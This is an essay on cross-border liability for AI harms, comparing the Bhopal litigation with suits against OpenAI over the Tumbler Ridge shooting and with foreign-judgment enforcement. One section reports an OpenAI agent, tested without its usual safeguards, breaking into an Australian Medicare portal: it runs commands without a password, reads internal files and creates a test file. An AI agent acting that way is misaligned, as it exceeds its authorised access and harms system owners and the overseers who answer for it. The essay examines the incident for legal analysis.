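A court in San Francisco now faces a similar decision about an AI company. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot dead her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her old school, and finally herself. In June 2025 OpenAI's safety system had flagged her conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. OpenAI closed her account but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

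The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled the safety team. It relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has said that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. No court has tested the allegations.

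Victims' families filed seven suits in April and survivors filed thirty more in early September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation; OpenAI's chief strategy officer said it would "continue to engage in good faith" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province announced its own suit on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) wrongly dates that suit to October. By mid-November there were 41 suits, including one by the local school district.

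OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2 September 2026), the company pointed out that the victims, police, mental-health providers and school officials were in British Columbia, along with much of the evidence about what caused the shooting. A California court could not compel these people to testify. OpenAI also said that the case involved the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun laws and schools. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there. Keenan had used the same phrase about India and the United States.

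Asked why she had sued in California, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, told reporters that the decision not to report the conversations was made south of the border (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In a filing on 5 November, the individual plaintiffs said that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They also argued that under British Columbia's wrongful death rules, some families could recover little more than funeral costs.

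OpenAI has taken the opposite position in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers are suing it over copyright. It objected to the case being heard there but lost an appeal in November, so the suit will go ahead, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions are consistent, because copying articles and failing to report a customer happen in different places. But they show why a judge who sends a case abroad should first get the company's binding consent to be sued there, as Keenan did.

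The parties have also fought over the chat logs. Sharma said in September that OpenAI had refused to give them to the province. By December the province and the school district had the complete logs and had attached them to their complaint. OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, citing a continuing police investigation, an American law on stored communications and the province's privacy law. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds. She wrote that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and references to third parties, and ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and their briefs on the forum question publicly on 8 December. The complete logs stay sealed for now, and the two sides have a week to discuss them and another week to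 bring a further motion.

OpenAI has also asked for dismissal on the merits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. No ruling on the forum motion had appeared by 7 December 2026.

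### Bhopal and Tumbler Ridge compared

| | Bhopal, 1986 | Tumbler Ridge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where people made the disputed safety decisions | Mainly at the plant, in Keenan's view; the victims also blamed UCC's design | At OpenAI in California, the plaintiffs say |
| Witnesses | Hundreds in India, few in the United States | OpenAI's staff in California; police, doctors and school staff in British Columbia |
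| Documents | Mostly in India, many with investigators | Chat logs and internal reviews at OpenAI; police, health and school records in British Columbia |
| The other court | Slow, with narrow discovery and little law on industrial accidents | Well equipped, but some families might recover very little |
| Local regulation | Indian agencies licensed and inspected the plant | OpenAI cites policing, health care, gun laws and schools |
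| What the local government wanted | An American trial, then by 1987 an Indian one | A trial in California |

The biggest difference is where the decision was made. At Bhopal, Indian staff ran the plant day to day, and UCC could plausibly say that its involvement had ended years earlier. OpenAI had no subsidiary running ChatGPT in Tumbler Ridge. If the plaintiffs are right, a few people in California read the conversations, argued about them and decided not to call the police. Their emails and testimony are central to the case, and a California court can compel both.

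OpenAI has a stronger argument on causation. The province says that a single telephone call could have prevented the shooting. To test that claim, a court has to know what the police would have done with the information in June 2025, and the officers who could answer are in Canada. Some of the other Canadian evidence is easier to get than OpenAI suggests, because the province and the school district are plaintiffs and can produce their own staff and records. Keenan found that a similar promise from the Indian government did not cover state or city officials. Here, the plaintiffs' cooperation would not cover the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, a federal force that is not a party. But most of the witnesses speak English, and the flight to San Francisco is short.

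OpenAI can show more easily than UCC could that the other court is adequate. British Columbia has experienced judges, class actions and a well-developed law of negligence. The plaintiffs object that they would recover too little there. When a child dies, provincial law compensates the parents mainly for financial support they would have received, and a 12-year-old provides none. Under *Piper*, that objection may not be enough to prevent dismissal. The Scottish families in that case also faced smaller awards at home, and the Supreme Court still thought they had a remedy. To accept the objection, a judge would have to decide that funeral costs are too small an award to count as a remedy at all.

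The public interests favouring dismissal look weaker for OpenAI than they did for UCC. Keenan relied heavily on India's having licensed the plant that leaked. British Columbia's schools and gun laws are part of the background to the shooting, but they do not govern when OpenAI must report a user. The province has also filed suit in San Francisco itself, so it would be hard to argue that a trial there insults it. The federal appeals court for the western states has been less willing than Keenan to dismiss such cases. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), it revived a suit by Peruvian villagers against an oil company based in Los Angeles, and recognised that California has a significant interest in giving a forum to people its companies have harmed. The villagers were helped by having an American environmental group as a co-plaintiff.

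A transfer could hurt OpenAI because the First Amendment would not protect it in a Canadian court. A company that asks to leave its home court usually expects lower damages or a lower chance of paying, but OpenAI would give up one of its main defences in exchange.

### What dismissal does to q

In the deterrence model, q is the chance that the company has to pay after an accident. If the home court dismisses the case with probability d, then

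q = (1 − d)·q_home + d·q_abroad

where q_home is the chance of having to pay if the home court keeps the case, and q_abroad is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose these are 70% and 20%. With an 80% chance of dismissal, q is 30%. With a 20% chance of dismissal, q is 60%. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, where the company needs to expect a bill of at least $4 billion, it would buy the precaution at the lower chance of dismissal and skip it at the higher one. The change comes at a 60% chance of dismissal.

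Keenan's footnote assumed that q_abroad equals q_home, in which case d drops out of the formula. His first condition, that UCC consent to the Indian courts' jurisdiction, raised q_abroad, because those courts might otherwise have struggled to establish power over the company. The conditions on payment and discovery would have raised it further, but the Second Circuit removed them. Whether New York's statute on foreign judgments was a good substitute for the payment condition depends on how courts enforce such judgments in practice.

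Dismissal can weaken deterrence by lowering the damages, even when it doesn't change q, the company's chance of having to pay. This is the more likely effect in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Suppose the company has a 70% chance of having to pay in either country, but the foreign court would award $2 billion for the harm and the home court $10 billion. The company then skips the precaution once the chance of dismissal exceeds about 54%. The example overstates the effect where the home court would apply foreign law to the damages, as Keenan expected to have to do. American juries and discovery might still have produced a larger award under Indian law, but how much larger is a guess.

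Dismissal also delays any payment. Twenty-one months passed between the first American suit against UCC and India's suit in Bhopal. At a discount rate of 8%, that delay reduces the payment's present value by about an eighth.

The Supreme Court had decided *Piper* three years before the leak at Bhopal, so UCC's lawyers could already have advised its managers that an American court would probably dismiss Indian victims' claims. AI developers have less basis for predicting a dismissal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so a ruling in the Tumbler Ridge cases, particularly one by the appeals court, would change how likely each company should consider a dismissal when its model hurts someone abroad.

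## Judgments of the victims' own courts

If an American judge dismisses their case, foreign victims can sue in their own country, and some would rather start there. A court there can visit the site and summon local witnesses, and the victims' lawyers know its law. That law may also be better for them. India's rule of absolute liability, for example, went further than American law.

The drawback is that the company and most of its money are abroad. The victims' court needs personal jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, and the victims have to prove their case with evidence that may be in another country. If they win and the company has too little property locally, they must seek recognition and enforcement, the step by which one country's courts give effect to a judgment from another. The chance that the company has to pay, q_abroad, is therefore the product of three chances:

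q_abroad = jurisdiction × proof × collection

With chances of 90%, 50% and 45%, it comes to about 20%, the value assumed in the earlier example.

### Jurisdiction over a foreign developer

UCC consented to Indian jurisdiction as a condition of having the New York case dismissed, so the Bhopal court could proceed against it without a dispute over jurisdiction. OpenAI has objected to being sued abroad, and courts in Canada and India have ruled on its objections, though only in copyright cases.

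News publishers are suing OpenAI in Ontario, accusing it of copying their articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it was not located in the province, did no business there, and had collected the articles and trained its models elsewhere, according to Medicine Hat News' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025). The trial court rejected this argument in November 2025. Canadian judges look for a "real and substantial connection" to the place where the plaintiff sues, and the court found one because OpenAI's services affected Canadian rights and markets, according to JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem*. The claims can go ahead against six OpenAI companies, according to the publishers' lawyers in *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, The Canadian Press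 reported.

Jurisdiction over a foreign company does not settle whether a country's law covers what the company did abroad, so a developer that loses on jurisdiction may still win by showing that it trained its models elsewhere. Barry Sookman (2025), who writes on Canadian technology law, treats these as separate questions, and distinguishes both from a court's power to make orders that take effect in other countries. The Ontario trial court deferred the question of how far Canadian copyright law reaches. Eleven days after the appeal ruling, Canada's Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama models in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026).

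The Delhi High Court reached a similar view of jurisdiction on 24 July 2026, when it ruled on the news agency ANI's request for a temporary order against OpenAI. According to *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), by the law firm AZB & Partners, the court relied on ANI having its main office in Delhi and on OpenAI marketing ChatGPT to people across India and answering their questions there. The court did not treat the location of the servers as decisive, because storing the articles abroad was only the last step in a chain that began with access from India, and because companies could otherwise escape Indian law by moving their servers. It still refused the order because the judge thought the training was probably fair dealing. The findings are provisional, and OpenAI can contest them at trial or on appeal.

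An injured person could probably establish jurisdiction more easily than a publisher can, because a physical injury has an obvious location. In *Moran v. Pyle* (1973), a light bulb made in Ontario electrocuted a man in Saskatchewan, and the Supreme Court of Canada let his family sue in Saskatchewan because the maker could foresee that people would use its bulbs there. In 2025 the same court applied the connection test to an injury and found no jurisdiction (Supreme Court of Canada, *Case in Brief*, 2025), but that claimant was hurt abroad, and his main link to Ontario was a credit card service that had arranged part of his trip. One of the Delhi court's two legal grounds is a copyright rule that lets owners sue where they have their office. The other is a general rule that lets people sue where part of their claim arose, which would cover an injury in India.

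The copyright rulings are less help to victims who never used the model, because both courts relied partly on OpenAI's dealings with local users. If a criminal in a third country uses a model to shut down an Indian hospital, the patients can rely only on the place of the harm. American judges, who may later have to enforce the judgment, often require more than that. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's machine injured a worker in New Jersey, and the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey had no jurisdiction because the company had not directed its business at that state. A developer that had never offered its model in India could make the same argument, though one with millions of Indian users would have trouble doing so.

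### Evidence held in California

After the leak at Bhopal, Indian investigators could seize the plant's records and question its workers. An AI model served over the internet leaves little evidence in the victims' country beyond what the user saved. The developer has the rest, including its logs, its safety tests and staff messages about them.

Section 1782 of the US federal judicial code partly makes up for this. It lets people involved in a foreign case ask the US court where a company or witness is found to order documents or testimony for use abroad. The judge can refuse, and in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court said the need for such help is less obvious when the evidence belongs to a party in the foreign case, because the foreign court can order that party to produce it. A developer sued abroad would make this argument.

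If the developer ignores the foreign court's order to produce evidence, the judge can usually assume that the evidence would have hurt the developer's case. That helps victims who know what to ask for. But victims may not know that a particular test or internal warning exists, and India's narrow discovery rules would hurt them most in that situation.

### How an Indian judgment would have reached New York

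UCIL's assets would have covered only a small part of a large award, so India would have had to collect most of it from UCC in the United States. No treaty required American courts to enforce an Indian judgment, so India would have relied on New York's version of the Uniform Foreign Money-Judgments Recognition Act, a 1962 model law that fifteen other states had adopted.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in a footnote to its 1987 *Decision in Re: Union Carbide Corporation*, set out how to enforce an Indian judgment in New York. India could have sued on the judgment or used a quicker procedure that asks for summary judgment at the start. The judge would not have retried the case. Once the court had converted the Indian judgment into a New York judgment, every other state would have had to honour it, including Connecticut, where UCC had its headquarters.

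The statute required a New York judge to refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the foreign country's courts were not impartial, if their procedures did not meet due process requirements, or if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. The judge could also refuse for reasons such as fraud, late notice to the defendant, or a claim repugnant to New York's public policy.

UCC had made several of these objections hard to use. It had accepted Indian jurisdiction and persuaded Keenan that India was the convenient place for a trial. It had also hired two of India's most senior advocates to praise the Indian courts, so it would have struggled to persuade the next judge that those courts were unfit to try the case.

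UCC could still have resisted enforcement by arguing that the Indian courts had denied it due process, a defence the Second Circuit had left open, as Environmental Law Reporter records. It could have pointed out that the Indian government was suing UCC while other plaintiffs in the Bhopal court were suing the government for failing to supervise the plant. Before any trial, the Bhopal judge had temporarily frozen all of UCC's assets, which UCC said disrupted its business worldwide. UCC could also have argued that an award based on its size was a penalty, and American courts don't normally enforce other countries' penalties.

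At the time, the statute's due process ground concerned the country's legal system as a whole, so it did not easily cover a complaint about one unfair trial. New York has since changed the statute. The current text, published by the New York State Senate, also lets a judge refuse if "the specific proceeding" was incompatible with due process or if there is substantial doubt about the court's integrity. The company has to prove the objection.

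The asset freeze was more useful to India than the New York statute. UCC got the freeze lifted in November 1986 by agreeing to keep $3.1 billion in assets, free of other creditors' claims, to pay any judgment, according to a note published by the American Society of International Law, *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal* (1987). India was claiming $3.3 billion, and it later complained about how UCC was carrying out the agreement. The statute did not cover an interim payment order because it applied only to final judgments.

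Suppose UCC's consent raised the chance of jurisdiction to 100%, and the asset pool raised the chance of collection from 45% to 90%. With the chance of proof still at 50%, q_abroad rises from about 20% to 45%. Even if the home court dismisses 80% of such cases, the company then has a 50% chance overall of having to pay, and it buys the precaution in the earlier example. But UCC made the agreement almost two years after the leak. Before the leak, its managers could have predicted that an American court would require consent to Indian jurisdiction, but they had little reason to expect a worldwide freeze on the company's assets. The agreement therefore made payment more likely but gave no one a reason to repair the refrigeration unit before the leak.

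### Chevron and the Ecuadorian judgment

The oil company Texaco, which Chevron bought in 2001, drilled in the Ecuadorian Amazon for more than two decades. Residents who blamed it for polluting their land and water sued in New York in 1993. Texaco praised Ecuador's courts and agreed to accept their jurisdiction, and the American courts dismissed the case under forum non conveniens. The final ruling came in 2002.

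The residents sued again in Ecuador. In February 2011 a court in the oil town of Lago Agrio ordered Chevron to pay about $18 billion, which Ecuador's highest court later cut to about $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost no property left in the country. It argued that Ecuador's courts, which Texaco had earlier praised, were corrupt.

Before the residents could ask any court to enforce the judgment, Chevron obtained an order from Judge Lewis Kaplan in New York forbidding them to do so anywhere outside Ecuador. The Second Circuit reversed the order, as Majkowski (2012) recounts in *The Recognition of "Ordinary" Mass Toxic Torts*. The judges held that New York's statute, which gives a company defences when someone tries to collect, does not let the company seek a worldwide ban on enforcement in advance.

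Kaplan then held a trial on Chevron's allegations of fraud. Chevron had used section 1782 to obtain outtakes from a documentary about the case, in which the residents' lawyers discussed their tactics. In 2014 Kaplan found that the team led by the American lawyer Steven Donziger had secretly written much of the Ecuadorian judgment and promised the judge $500,000. He barred Donziger and two of the residents from enforcing the judgment in American courts, and the Second Circuit upheld his ruling in 2016. Donziger denies the bribery. The main witness who alleged it was a former Ecuadorian judge whom Chevron had paid and moved to the United States.

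The residents also tried to enforce the judgment in Canada, where Chevron has a valuable subsidiary. The Supreme Court of Canada let the case proceed in 2015, but three years later the Ontario Court of Appeal held that the subsidiary's property did not belong to Chevron. Courts in Argentina and Brazil also rejected the residents' attempts.

If Kaplan's findings are right, New York law worked as it should, and the case is poor evidence that companies can avoid paying honest judgments. It is better evidence that judgments are expensive to collect. A company with Chevron's money can hire lawyers in every country where it has assets. The residents needed to win in only one of those countries, but they had to pay for each attempt. Texaco had agreed to accept Ecuador's jurisdiction but kept the right to contest the judgment. Keenan's payment condition, had it not been deleted, would have bound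 UCC more tightly than that, though its due process exception would still have allowed UCC to allege fraud.

Victims can also lose when their government changes the law too far in their favour. In 2009 a federal judge in Florida refused to enforce a $97 million judgment that banana workers had won in Nicaragua against Dole and Dow Chemical, over a pesticide they said had made them sterile. Nicaragua had passed a law for these cases that set minimum damages and presumed the pesticide was the cause, and the judge thought this denied the companies due process. India's 1985 Bhopal law was less open to that objection because it changed who could sue for the victims but not what they had to prove. Absolute liability would also have been easier to defend as a general rule, since India's Supreme Court had announced it in the Oleum gas case, which was against an Indian company.

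### The Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Conference on Private International Law's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) could make collection more predictable. It requires courts in member countries to enforce qualifying judgments from other members without reviewing the merits. Courts can still refuse for listed reasons, including fraud and unfair procedure. They can also refuse to enforce any part of an award that exceeds the victim's actual loss, which would put damages scaled to the company's size at risk.

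To qualify, a judgment must have one of the links to its country of origin listed in Article 5. The link for injuries, Article 5(1)(j), covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, but only if the act or omission "directly causing such harm" took place in that country, regardless of where the harm occurred. An injury in India is therefore not enough to make an Indian judgment enforceable under this rule.

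Suppose a hospital in Mumbai relies on a model trained and served from California, the model recommends the wrong dose, and a patient dies. The family wins in an Indian court. If India and the United States had both joined the treaty, the family would need one of these links:

| Article | Required link to India | Does the family's judgment qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) | The developer's registered seat, place of incorporation, head office or main place of business | No |
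| 5(1)(d) | A branch that is not a separate company, and whose activities gave rise to the claim | Not if the Indian office is a subsidiary or had no part in the harm |
| 5(1)(e) | The developer expressly consented to jurisdiction during the case | Only if it chose to |
| 5(1)(f) | The developer argued the merits without objecting to jurisdiction in time | Only if it failed to object |
| 5(1)(j) | The act or omission that directly caused the death | Doubtful |

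The official commentary, written for HCCH by Francisco Garcimartín and Geneviève Saumier, discusses a similar problem with manufactured goods. If a defective design caused the injury, the relevant act may have taken place where the manufacturer is. If the claim is failure to warn, the omission arguably took place where people bought or used the product. The family's lawyers would therefore do better to argue that the developer failed to warn the hospital than that it trained the model badly. They would have a further argument if the developer ran the model on servers in India.

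Many likely AI harms fall outside Article 5(1)(j). A criminal who uses a model to empty bank accounts, for example, causes no physical injury and damages no tangible property. The treaty also excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, so it would not cover the Ontario and Delhi copyright cases.

The rule would have created a tension at Bhopal too. The gas escaped in India, but a court has to find a link for each defendant separately, and UCC itself contributed through its design and decisions made at headquarters. The better India proved that those decisions caused the leak, the easier it would have been for UCC to argue that the relevant act took place in the United States. (UCC's consent might have provided another link.) The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs stress that OpenAI made its decision in California. That helps them keep the case there, but it would count against a British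 Columbia judgment under Article 5(1)(j).

None of this currently binds American courts. According to HCCH's list of members, the United States signed the treaty in March 2022 but has not ratified it, and India, Canada and Australia have not signed it. The treaty took effect in September 2023 for Ukraine and the European Union, except Denmark. Uruguay followed in 2024, the United Kingdom in July 2025, and Albania, Montenegro and Andorra in 2026. A German victim could use the treaty to reach a developer's assets in London, provided she began her case after the treaty took effect in the United Kingdom and the case had one of the required links.

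The treaty sets a minimum, and countries can enforce more judgments under their own laws. An Indian victim of a Californian developer would rely on California's recognition statute. Under it, judges accept a foreign court's jurisdiction if the company consented, appeared voluntarily, or had an office in that country whose business gave rise to the claim, and they may accept other grounds. American ratification would therefore do little for people injured abroad by models trained in California, even if their own countries joined.

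### The agent in the Australian portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then ran commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

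OpenAI says it discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later. It took another 30 days, 84 in all, to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, in an email to a public inbox (Stone 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). The company later apologised and admitted that it should have told the government when it learned of the breach in August (Smalley and Greig 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It said it had waited so that it could investigate first and give a full account. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised "legal consequences", though nobody had yet taken this kind of autonomous hacking to court.

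Patients would have little to claim for, because OpenAI and the government found no sign that the agent had reached their records. The government's loss is the cost of investigating the break-in and securing the portal. Stone asked officials how much that was, and nobody could tell him. If fifty people had each spent a month on the work, at A$15,000 per person, the bill would be A$750,000, perhaps less than the cost of suing OpenAI. Australian courts are also cautious about compensating purely financial losses in negligence cases.

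An Australian court could probably take the case. Its rules allow suits against foreign companies over wrongs that cause damage in Australia, and Australian judges decline a case only if their court is a "clearly inappropriate forum", a test that is harder for the company to meet than the American one. But a claim in California might be better, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorised access, including governments, recover the cost of responding once it reaches $5,000 in a year. The access has to be intentional, and OpenAI would argue that nobody there meant the agent to break in. No court has settled whose intention counts when a model gains the access.

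Services Australia's server records can show what the agent did on the portal. OpenAI has the agent's instructions, the record of its other steps, and any evidence of what its staff knew about the missing safeguards. Stone says AI companies hold almost all the evidence that an affected organisation needs. A suit in California would let Australia use American discovery to seek this evidence, which is another reason to sue there.

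If Australia won at home and OpenAI refused to pay, Australia could try to seize money that Australian customers owed the company, or ask a California court to enforce the judgment under the state's statute. The Hague treaty would not help even if both countries joined, because the agent injured nobody and damaged nothing tangible. OpenAI would probably pay a small award anyway, since it sells to Australians and wants the government's goodwill. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that the Australian inquiry will also examine whether prosecutors could charge the company. A criminal fine would be harder to collect in the United States than damages, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign fines.

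People in Bhopal knew that gas had escaped without UCC telling them. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, which found it only by reviewing the records of billions of agent runs. The break-in is therefore closer than Bhopal to Shavell's example of a firm that dumps waste at night, which should pay more than the loss it causes. Higher damages would give developers more reason to prevent break-ins, but also more reason not to look for them or report them. Stone wants the law to require disclosure, which would at least penalize silence too.

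## Which company in the group answers

UCIL ran the Bhopal plant, but its parent, UCC, had most of the money. India's $3.3 billion claim was worth very little if it could collect only from UCIL, so the two sides fought over whether UCC was liable for the disaster. No court gave a final ruling on that question in the compensation case.

### Ways to reach a parent company

Suppose an American company with $10 billion owns all the shares in an Indian company worth $100 million, and a leak at the Indian company's plant does $10 billion of harm. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not owe the company's debts. The parent therefore loses $100 million, the corporate veil protects the rest of its money, and most of the harm goes uncompensated.

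The victims can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which would make the parent liable for the subsidiary's debts. Courts rarely agree unless the parent used the subsidiary as a sham or to commit fraud. The victims can also sue the parent for breaching its own duty of care, for instance because its engineers told the plant to run without refrigeration. This doesn't require piercing the veil, because the parent is liable for its own carelessness. Or they can argue for enterprise liability, which treats the whole group as one actor, so they don't have to prove a sham or a careless act by the parent.

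Limited liability exists because it encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run. Cassels (1991), in *The Uncertain Promise of Law*, points out that lenders can protect themselves against it. A bank can check the subsidiary's finances before lending, or ask for more security, but a family living beside the plant can do neither.

### India's theory and UCC's reply

When India sued UCC in New York in April 1985, it called the company a "monolithic multinational" whose power no country effectively controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government of India Sues Union Carbide on Bhopal Plant Disaster*. India named its theory "multinational enterprise liability". The Christian Science Monitor's *India brings its Bhopal claim against Union Carbide to US* reported India's argument that responsibility is hard to pinpoint inside such a group. Because the companies act together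 for one global purpose, India argued, the parent should have to prevent disasters and pay for them.

UCC answered that it was only a shareholder in UCIL and dealt with it at arm's length. Cassels writes that UCC's lawyers even denied that multinational corporations exist.

India also made the narrower claim that UCC had a duty of its own to supervise the plant, keep its safety systems up to date and warn of hazards. To prove this, India had to show what UCC's own staff had done or failed to do, whereas for enterprise liability it could rely on UCC's majority shareholding and power over the board, which were easy to prove.

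### Design, audits and money

UCC admitted in its written defence of December 1986 that it had supplied the design packages and sent technicians to help start up the methyl isocyanate unit. The Leaflet's *Bhopal gas tragedy forty years of struggle for justice*, which takes the victims' side, quotes a warranty that the packages were "the best manufacturing information presently available". UCC added that its design provided for cooling the tanks, which helps its case because it suggests that the plant had this safeguard and somebody in Bhopal turned it off. UCC also told Judge Keenan that Indian firms had supplied the tank and its instruments.

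The two sides disagreed about who employed the project manager, John Couvaras. The victims' lawyers cited his status as an "international employee" to argue that the group moved staff around as if it were one company. UCC's witness said that he worked mainly for UCIL and that the label was a way of calculating his pension.

UCC gave a similar explanation of its safety audits. It said that its staff had surveyed the plant in 1982 at UCIL's request and that only the plant's managers were responsible for acting on the findings. After a leak of phosgene, another poisonous gas, killed a maintenance worker in December 1981, a report went to UCC's management in the United States. The victims' lawyers said the report called for more training by American staff. UCC replied that it had merely received a copy.

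On 10 September 1984, a safety survey of UCC's own methyl isocyanate plant at Institute, West Virginia, reported that a runaway reaction could occur in the storage tanks. India alleged that UCC never disclosed the survey. If that is true, UCC itself had the crucial warning twelve weeks before the leak, and UCIL's independence would not excuse withholding it.

There is much less evidence about money. The Bhopal plant had been losing money for years and skilled employees had left, according to Cassels, and in the months before the leak UCC was considering ways to get rid of its Indian business. Keenan mentioned plant budgets only as possibly relevant. No civil trial established who decided how much to spend on maintenance, or whether UCC had set the limit. This gap is serious because a parent can make a plant more dangerous by restricting its budget, without giving any instruction about safety.

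### The interim payment orders

Three years after the leak, the victims had received almost nothing. Judge Deo of the Bhopal District Court had spent 1987 pressing for a settlement. When talks broke down, on 17 December he ordered UCC to pay Rs 350 crore, about $270 million, in interim compensation. He asked whether the victims could survive until the lawyers had collected exact data on their injuries. UCC appealed, arguing that he was awarding damages without a trial.

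The appeal went to Justice S. K. Seth of the Madhya Pradesh High Court. On 4 April 1988 he agreed that UCC should pay, but cut the sum to Rs 250 crore. That was $192 million, and UCC had until 4 June to pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Indian law had no rule for such payments, so Seth borrowed one from an English statute, reasoning that a long wait for trial causes more hardship in a developing country than in England. He treated the payment as damages, so he had to decide whether India had a strong enough case against UCC.

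UCC relied on the corporate veil. Its strongest authority was *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), the English decision that made a company legally separate from its owners. Seth replied that courts had since made more and more exceptions, including one for companies so closely connected that they are in effect a single business. On the evidence so far, he found that UCC had real control of the Bhopal plant because it held most of UCIL's shares and controlled its board and management. He added that if UCC had chosen not to involve itself in safety, that was "entirely its choice" and did not excuse it.

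The order gave UCC no way to recover the money if it won at trial, as Cassels points out. India Environment Portal's *Justice remains mirage for Bhopal gas victims* praises Seth for limiting the sum to what India could readily collect within the country, which would have avoided a fight in American courts. But Rs 250 crore was far more than the value of UCIL's Indian assets, which were estimated at Rs 100 crore.

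Both sides appealed to the Supreme Court. The government's lawyers decided that they could defend an interim payment only by showing that UCC was bound to lose in the end, so the appeal became something like a full trial, but without the evidence a trial would have had. They argued that UCC was liable however the leak had happened and whatever its connection with UCIL. In February 1989 the Chief Justice interrupted one of them to announce the settlement. UCC never made the interim payment, and the Supreme Court did not rule on whether to lift the corporate veil.

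### The reward for keeping away

Keenan had sent the case to India partly because of UCC's distance from the plant, and company lawyers noticed. A. C. Seward, a lawyer at the drug company Upjohn, advised in 1987 that headquarters should keep to strategy and policy and give subsidiaries "as much autonomy as possible concerning operating matters". Cassels, who quotes the advice, thinks UCC had arguably done this at Bhopal.

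The earlier example, in which a $20 million precaution halves a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, shows why the advice is attractive. A parent that leaves safety to its $100 million subsidiary risks only that investment, an expected loss of $1 million a year. If a court can hold the parent liable only for its own involvement, it has no financial reason to spend the $20 million. Under enterprise liability without proof of fault, the parent faces expected damages of $100 million a year if it does nothing. Buying the precaution reduces its total expected cost to $70 million, which is $20 million for the precaution and $50 million in remaining expected damages. Seth's reasoning has the same effect, because under it a parent gains nothing by leaving its control unused.

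Multinationals object that enterprise liability would drive investment away and force them to manage businesses that really are independent. In 1989 Indian officials told Cassels that investors had raised the Bhopal rulings in negotiations, and the Economic Times reported that one company had postponed an investment partly because of them. A director of the consumer goods company Unilever doubted that any chemical company would do so. There was little evidence for either view, because the rulings had not yet cost any company money. To meet the objection, some advocates of enterprise liability would presume the parent responsible unless it proved that it had nothing to do with the danger.

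### From UCIL to Eveready, and from UCC to Dow

UCC's shares in UCIL were its main asset in India. After UCC failed to appear in the criminal case, the Bhopal magistrate prepared to seize them. In April 1992 UCC announced that it had given the shares to a London trust, which would use them to build a hospital in Bhopal. The magistrate refused to recognise the gift and seized the shares, but in 1994 the Supreme Court allowed their sale. McLeod Russel, an Indian tea company, bought them for Rs 170 crore and renamed UCIL Eveready Industries India. The courts later released the money for the hospital, but the sale had left India without its main means of putting pressure on UCC.

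The 1989 settlement had dealt with the gas leak, so later claims mostly concerned chemical waste that was polluting the soil and groundwater. In *Sahu v. Union Carbide*, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2012) rejected residents' three arguments for holding UCC liable: that UCC had taken part in the activities that caused the pollution, that it had worked in concert with UCIL, and that UCIL was its alter ego, meaning the two were really one company. The appeals court agreed in 2013. Oneindia's *'Union Carbide had direct role in designing, building Bhopal plant'* reports that residents tried again with statements from former employees that UCC had provided critical designs for the waste system. They lost that case too. UCC maintains that its former subsidiary alone is responsible for the site.

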